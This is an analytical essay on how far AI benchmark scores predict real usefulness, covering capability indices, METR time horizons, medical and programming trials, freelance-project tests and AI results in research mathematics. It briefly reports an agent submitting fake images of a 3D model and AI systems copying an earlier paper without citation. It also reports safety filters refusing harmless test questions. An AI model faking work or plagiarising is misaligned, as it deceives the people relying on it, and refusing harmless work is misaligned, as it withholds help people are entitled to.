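One possible repair is to join many tests of different difficulty into a single long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for this, and Epoch AI uses it to publish the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model an ability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

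score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. The score is near 0% when the model's ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and near 100% when its ability is far above.

For example, suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. According to the formula, X is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the two benchmarks are 3 units apart. Model Y is tested only on the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark. Model Z is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark. Z is therefore 2 units better than Y, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

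Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks, including MMLU, by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. They put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's published index has used a different scaling, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a model at 150 is 50% better than one at 100.

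It is harder to tell whether equal steps on the index are equal amounts of progress. Using the S-curve amounts to choosing the odds column of the table at the start of this section, because multiplying the odds by a given factor always counts as the same gain in ability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 54% is worth 0.16 units, and one from 95% to 99% is worth 1.65, about ten times as much.

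Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line, any two four-point rises on the same benchmark represent the same amount of progress. The curve explains 86% of the variation in scores and the line 87%, so, as Lewis points out, they fit the data about equally well. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the last rise in the table represents ten times as much progress as the first or the same amount. The choice matters less for the overall trend, because that is estimated from many models and benchmarks, and Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave its broad shape unchanged.

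Lewis has a more serious worry about how the mix of benchmarks changes. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Researchers also released many new tests that year of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration. But Lewis admits that a real acceleration would fit the same data.

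### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

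METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-curve to the results, which shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks take people longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

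The two hours in GPT-5's figure are the time the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster. The figure also doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do anything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task.

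METR's tasks became too easy for the newest models, as MMLU's questions had. In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months, so models soon caught up with the longest tasks. METR enlarged the task set in January 2026 but described the new version as "nearly saturated" in February (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) called the measure saturated.

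That description applied to the old tasks. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful.

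Hours are easier to understand than ECI units, but they aren't equal units of progress either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis notes that if ability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more believable result. The horizon doubled about 1.3 times in this update, compared with about 6.2 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

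Doublings of a model's time horizon aren't equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty grows with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly grew between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

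The same test results can show steady or rapidly accelerating progress, depending on the measure used. Lewis found that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it solves. A chart of the share of tasks solved shows fairly steady progress, with a steeper stretch from 2024, while a chart of the horizon in hours curves sharply upwards.

### What "twice as fast" means

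The choice of unit matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one condition is that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. "Twice as fast" has no definite meaning unless the scale used to measure capabilities has equal units.

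METR examined this question at Anthropic in October 2026, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Measured on the ECI, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before. METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times.

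A different scale could change the factor of two, but it would be less likely to remove the speed-up, because stretching a scale smoothly turns a straight line into a gentle curve, not a sudden bend. A change in the benchmarks could still create a false bend, as Lewis suspects happened in 2024. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact size, and the index is not precise enough to support a policy threshold of exactly two.

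### Why do scores on different tests rise together?

Combining benchmarks into one number works only because models that do well on one tend to do well on others, even in unrelated subjects. The ECI correlates closely with METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the scores rise together. Companies may work on many subjects separately, for instance by buying training data for each, and make sure that every new model improves on all of them. Or there may be an underlying general ability, like the one IQ tests are meant to measure in people, so that improving it raises every score at once.

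The correlation doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because any two scores that rise over the years will be correlated when one compares old models with new ones. Comparing models from the same period is more revealing. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to do better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's showed the reverse. More recently, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 scored nearly the same on GPQA Diamond but very differently on Terminal-Bench. Differences this large suggest that a model's scores depend heavily on what its company chooses to train for.

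But separate training for each subject can't easily explain gains on tasks that nobody trained for. Models have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from a game it hasn't named, which developers are unlikely to have used in training. Models also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. However, when Epoch AI had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, they improved little or not at all.

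Both explanations are probably partly right. A general ability would explain the gains on unfamiliar puzzles, and targeted training would explain the uneven profiles of models released at about the same time. If so, a higher MMLU or IMO score is a reason to expect some improvement elsewhere, but it is a weak guide to how much, especially in subjects that developers have neglected.

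## Do higher scores mean more useful AI?

A model that gets 90% on a medical exam knows a lot of medicine, but we can't tell from the score whether someone with a bad headache should ask it for advice. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It depends on what someone concludes from the score, so a test can be valid for one conclusion but not another. MMLU's medical questions are a reasonable test of textbook knowledge but a much more doubtful test of how well a model helps a patient.

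Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for evidence of construct validity, which means that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 53% of the papers presenting the benchmarks gave any such evidence. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned something experts disagree about, such as harmlessness. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language. About 41% used at least some invented situations, and 37% used exam-style questions or similar stand-ins for real work. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

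Questions borrowed from exams also reflect the habits of the people who set them. The AIME, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a high AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

A benchmark's name can mislead. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning tests often ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did. The reasoning tests should have agreed more closely if the two kinds of test measured different abilities. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

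Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability could account for many of the scores. Their models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. So a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved.

### Medical knowledge and medical help

The clearest test of whether exam performance carries over to practice is a trial at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being ill in written scenarios. Each person chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups each used a chatbot running GPT-4o,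 Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and websites such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing the level of care than the control group, which had no chatbot, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

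The transcripts show two reasons why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users' final answers. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users gave incomplete information at the start, and only seven of them added more later. Second, many users who received a correct suggestion didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people without medical training had to choose between them. The conditions they chose were right 39% of the time, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

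The models made some of the mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' performance on exam questions did not predict this. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

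The trial probably overstates the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The participants also weren't really ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that it does, because the exam gives the model every relevant symptom in advance.

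Medical students got a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. The trial was small and used only a few cases, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Medical students know which details matter and can judge a model's suggestions, and a model's stored knowledge should help most with a rare disease. The same kind of exam knowledge can therefore help some users a great deal without helping others at all.

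### Experienced programmers at work

Software should be a favourable case for AI, since models do well on programming tests and programmers can try out the code. In 2025 METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. As the programmer Simon Willison describes it, 16 developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

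Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown was likely but its size was very uncertain. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

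The result applies to programmers who already knew their projects well and used the AI tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. But it does show that good scores on programming tests, expert opinion and users' impressions can all agree and still be wrong about a particular kind of work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and published the results in February (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result on its own rules out AI having made no difference. But the returning developers' result changed a lot from the first trial, and their intervals from the two trials barely overlap.

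METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial had trouble keeping the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

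Because the experiment was failing, METR turned to a survey. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and that they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. In 2025, people had misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points, and there is no strong reason to think they have become better judges since. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, though the rise from 1.3 to 2 fits the second trial's evidence that the tools had improved.

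### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index measures whether an AI agent (a model that can use software and carry out many steps on its own) can do an entire freelance job. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. The index includes 240 projects, such as product designs, animations, floor plans, audio and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

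Human evaluators compare the agent's files with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. Three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among them. This is reassuring, although evaluators can easily agree when nearly all the work is bad.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
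|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Fable 5's July score was roughly twice the runner-up's, The Decoder reported. Stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

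Better models account for only part of the rise. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, explains that the July agents also had better software around them. One agent did the work while a second played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent them back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, three times as much as the other models and not far below what the median project paid. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead.

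Most of the models with these low scores belong to the generation that comes close to the maximum on multiple-choice tests. Answering a graduate-level science question and delivering a usable animation require different skills, so the two percentages shouldn't match. But someone who reads that a model "beats experts" with 90% on an exam might expect it to complete more than one freelance project in six.

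The automation rate counts a nearly finished animation as a failure, so the projects that failed weren't necessarily worthless. Partial credit can make a model look more useful than it is. Epoch AI tried out AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summed up the results of the same test, which covered six models and 11 tasks, as "not yet". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that none of six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. A model that meets two-thirds of a task's requirements can still leave a person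 with a lot of work, especially if that person has to find out which requirements the model missed.

Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why benchmark scores outpace practical use. Benchmark designers set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to match what a job demands, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Companies also sometimes train their models for the test, as a student might study for a college entrance exam.

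Marking is a serious obstacle for realistic tests. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of people on the Remote Labor Index. According to 新智元, the judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Automatic marking would have made the index much more like an ordinary benchmark, with higher scores that were less connected to what a client would pay for.

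### Right once and right every time

An average score also leaves out how reliably a model repeats its success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in each family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

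Each model answered every question six times. The first column of scores below is the ordinary average. The second is the estimated chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 answers in all.

| Model | One answer | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
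| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% when judged on a single answer, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4 under that measure. Part of the gap arose because safety filters blocked some harmless questions, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

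Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers have to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its actual rate was 92.4%, because it nearly always gets the same few questions wrong. Users can learn to work around these mistakes. Mistakes that come and go, which accounted for about half of the shortfall across all the models, are harder to guard against.

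The benchmark can't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues had people answer one question from each family, once per person, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The best models beat that on a single answer, and no one tested the people's consistency by having them answer 16 times. The questions are also a biased sample of easy tasks, since each was included only if at least one earlier model got it wrong. A model that scores 86% here would do better on simple questions chosen without looking for failures.

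Different questions were hard for people and for models. People did best on questions about pictures, which were the models' weakest area. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misreading a direction, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Someone who checks an AI's work only where the task seems difficult is therefore likely to miss its mistakes.

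Reliability matters even more in long tasks. METR's headline time horizons allow a model to fail half the time, which few employers would accept. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. With a 50% horizon of H minutes, its chance of finishing a task of t minutes is

P = 0.5^(t/H).

For GPT-5, H is 137 minutes. The formula then gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 44 minutes, and a 99% chance on tasks of about 2 minutes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that fits a similar model to METR's data and puts the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% one, a little shorter than the formula gives. The 99% estimate is much less certain, because METR's tasks weren't designed to measure failure rates that low. Still, a headline time horizon can be many times longer than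 the tasks a company could safely leave unchecked.

### When a test makes a model look worse than it is

The evidence so far mostly concerns models that do worse in use than on tests. Models can also do better in use, usually because real users would allow them something that is not allowed on the test.

A strict answer format can lower a model's score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of asking models how urgently a patient needs care. In one, the model had to choose a single letter using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. In the other, the request was in natural language. The same five models averaged 63.6% with the strict format and 70.1% with the natural one, a modest difference of 6.5 points.

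Limiting how long a model can reason can greatly lower its score, at least on some tasks. On the mathematical and rule-following questions in Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered every question correctly in 97.5% of the families of questions with high reasoning effort, and in 55.1% with low effort. On visual questions, high effort raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. So a test that tightly limits reasoning could badly understate how well a model handles text, while still measuring fairly how well it handles images.

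Kelly and colleagues also gave the models no tools. That is sensible for measuring the model itself, but some questions involve reversing or editing strings of letters, which a model with a programming tool could do with a line of code. On the Remote Labor Index, where agents did have tools, the Center for AI Safety credits the second agent's checks with turning extra spending into better work. An agent that hands in its first attempt cannot correct mistakes it could have found itself.

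Time limits are harder to interpret because they also affect people. Margondai and colleagues describe a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, so a short test would have understated the experts' ability rather than the AI's.

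Good evidence also suggests that what models can do has grown as scores have risen. The Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI work with human work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Margondai and colleagues report that performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models, and the best 2025 model matched or beat the professionals on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, and the graders often disagreed with each other, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single score. But the two tests come from different organisations, both use human judges to compare AI work with professional work, and both show fast improvement. METR's two trials with developers point in the same direction.

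### Which conclusions hold up

The safest conclusion from a high score is that the model will do well on more questions of the same kind. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, says that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, are good at answering similar science questions. He considers it a mistake to call this "PhD-level science", since PhD students spend little time answering multiple-choice questions.

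A large gain across many tests is also a fair reason to expect a model to do more useful work, but it can't show what share of a job the model can do. In 2025 the best models came close to matching professionals on half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use work that people are paid for, but someone predicting what would happen to office jobs from just one of them would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which they chose.

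Which test is the better guide depends on the work. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to look at and judge what it has made, and models are still weak at vision. Task length also seems to matter less there than METR's results suggest. According to 新智元, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in programming, but this pattern doesn't hold for the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

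The Oxford trial is strong evidence that nobody can tell from what a model knows whether it will help a user, and that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. The trial with medical students suggests that the people most likely to benefit are those who could already judge the answer. Surveys by Epoch AI show that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, so they have to supply the missing context and catch the mistakes.

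Test scores best predict an AI's usefulness in work that resembles a test, with complete instructions and a quick way to check the result. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark is an extreme example. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but it can read the documentation and run the original any number of times to compare results. One agent rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but calls the guess extremely speculative. Few jobs come with such precise instructions, but research mathematics is closer to a test than most work because a computer can check a finished proof.

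## Did olympiad results foretell research mathematics?

If a contest score predicts anything outside contests, it should predict success in research mathematics, since contest problems and research both end in a proof that someone can check. Events in 2025 and 2026 allow an unusually direct test. When AI models first reached gold level at the IMO in July 2025, several people publicly predicted whether research results would follow, and the outcome was known within 16 months.

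### What a contest leaves out

An IMO contestant knows that every problem has a solution that a student can find in an hour or two using only school mathematics. This helps a lot, because a contestant who is stuck has probably missed something simple. A mathematician who has been stuck for two years may have done the same, but the problem may also need a theory that nobody has developed, or the statement may be false.

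Research also has no time limit. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, compared the 90 minutes an IMO contestant has per problem with the months or years that good research takes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University wrote in Scientific American that a frontier research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours.

A researcher must also know what others have already proved, which takes years to learn in many fields. Riehl found that chatbots were usually right about standard topics but subtly wrong about current research. Every model Riehl asked applied a fact about ordinary categories (a kind of abstract structure) to infinite-dimensional ones, where specialists know it is false. Olympiad problems don't cover this subject, so they could not expose the mistake.

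A committee chooses the IMO problems, but researchers have to find their own. An IMO score doesn't measure the ability to find a good research question, which is one whose answer would matter and that someone has a chance of answering.

### The predictions of 2025

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematics professor at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, made the clearest optimistic forecast. He thought mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems, according to South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. He reasoned that the new models could solve hard problems in ordinary language, so mathematicians could work with them directly. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the olympiad result a possible "moon-landing moment". Before the contest, former Google chief executive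 Eric Schmidt had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" in their essay *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). They thought the skills tested at the IMO were sometimes useful in research but far from the most important ones. Many top mathematicians did badly in such contests, and many medallists became competent but unremarkable mathematicians. As far as Davis and Marcus knew, the only theorem of even middling importance that an AI system had proved on its own was the Robbins conjecture in algebra, in 1996.

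Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not have helped any of the researchers there. Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". Litt named several obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, but said AI might soon overcome some or all of them.

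These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Jung expected AI to help mathematicians with unsolved problems, a much weaker claim than Schmidt's forecast of a world-class AI mathematician. Litt said only that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wasn't yet in sight. The disagreement was over whether skill at contest problems would carry over to research at all.

The comparison with human medallists was weaker evidence than it sounded. A student with a gold medal still has to spend years learning the literature, whereas a language model has already trained on much of it. Riehl's example shows that this training didn't guarantee a correct answer in 2025. But we can infer little from Buzzard's lack of knowledge at 18 about a system that has trained on much of the literature and still makes mistakes.

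### The first test on real research

In early 2026, Litt said on the Epoch AI podcast *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that IMO gold was still a good baseline for the hardest problem AI could solve, apart from a few open problems. That May, an OpenAI chatbot solved the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the problem as an example of the significant autonomous contributions AI had made to research by July.

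One success doesn't show how often a system fails, because companies can try many problems and announce only the ones they solve. The First Proof project was designed to measure how often AI systems fail. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes the project's second round, whose results came out in June 2026. Ten researchers from different fields each contributed a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems without human help, and 30 mathematicians assessed the answers.

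A proof counted as basically correct if it had only minor, easily repaired flaws, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". The best system, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems by Castelvecchi's count. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven, because some answers were borderline. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, without added software, solved four or five.

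The ETH system also used ChatGPT, but when it got stuck it could query a "council" of models, including Claude and Gemini. The program surrounding the model therefore added about two solved problems out of ten. Such a program had also greatly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's IMO score a year earlier.

The human score behind Castelvecchi's headline, that humans outperformed AI, was bound to be ten out of ten, because each problem came from someone who had already solved it. Few mathematicians could have solved even half of the others' problems, which came from unrelated fields. But the test was easier than open research in one respect, because every question, like an IMO problem, was known to have a solution that people could find.

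Three of the problems were not solved by any of the four systems. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said the systems sometimes lacked one more unexpected idea, and sometimes had the right approach but couldn't work out all the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature. This fits the sceptics' view that olympiad skill would carry over only partly to research.

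The models were also good at finding obscure references and persistently trying well-known techniques. One system completed an approach that the problem's contributors had considered but found too tedious. Several systems solved problem 2 by adapting an earlier paper without citing it, in places copying its phrases line by line.

Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in model fees, and experts then had to read them. Failed attempts are a bigger burden in research than at an olympiad, where they only lose points, because someone has to discover that they failed.

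First Proof admitted only publicly available systems, so it excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In a trial round in February, companies' internal systems had done far better than their public ones. The June scores therefore fairly measured the systems mathematicians could use, but probably underestimated what the companies' best systems could do.

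### The second half of 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, including solutions to three Erdős problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes until then had all been on Erdős problems. Many of these are short to state and need little background, as olympiad problems do, so the sceptics could still say that AI was succeeding mainly on research problems that resemble contest problems.

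On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete, computer-checked proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so OpenAI's model mostly proved general statements.

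Three of the autumn's results show how far this work is from school mathematics.

**The zeros of the zeta function.** The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros whose position was in doubt lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. For over a century, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge, which gets thinner farther along the strip. OpenAI's October paper proved that the strip contains no zeros to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8.

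This means the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the prediction is off by no more than about 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis lowers that limit to about 10⁴⁰. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November, sixteen months after Litt's "Obviously not".

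**The Unique Games Conjecture.** Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams, with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best split for a very large class, but a fast method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, which means a fast method for doing so would give fast methods for thousands of other problems believed to have none. It also implies limits for many other optimisation problems, though the percentage varies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists OpenAI's proof of the conjecture among October's most important results.

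In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, writing out either one takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. The permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw proving this as a step towards the more famous question of P versus NP, which is still open.

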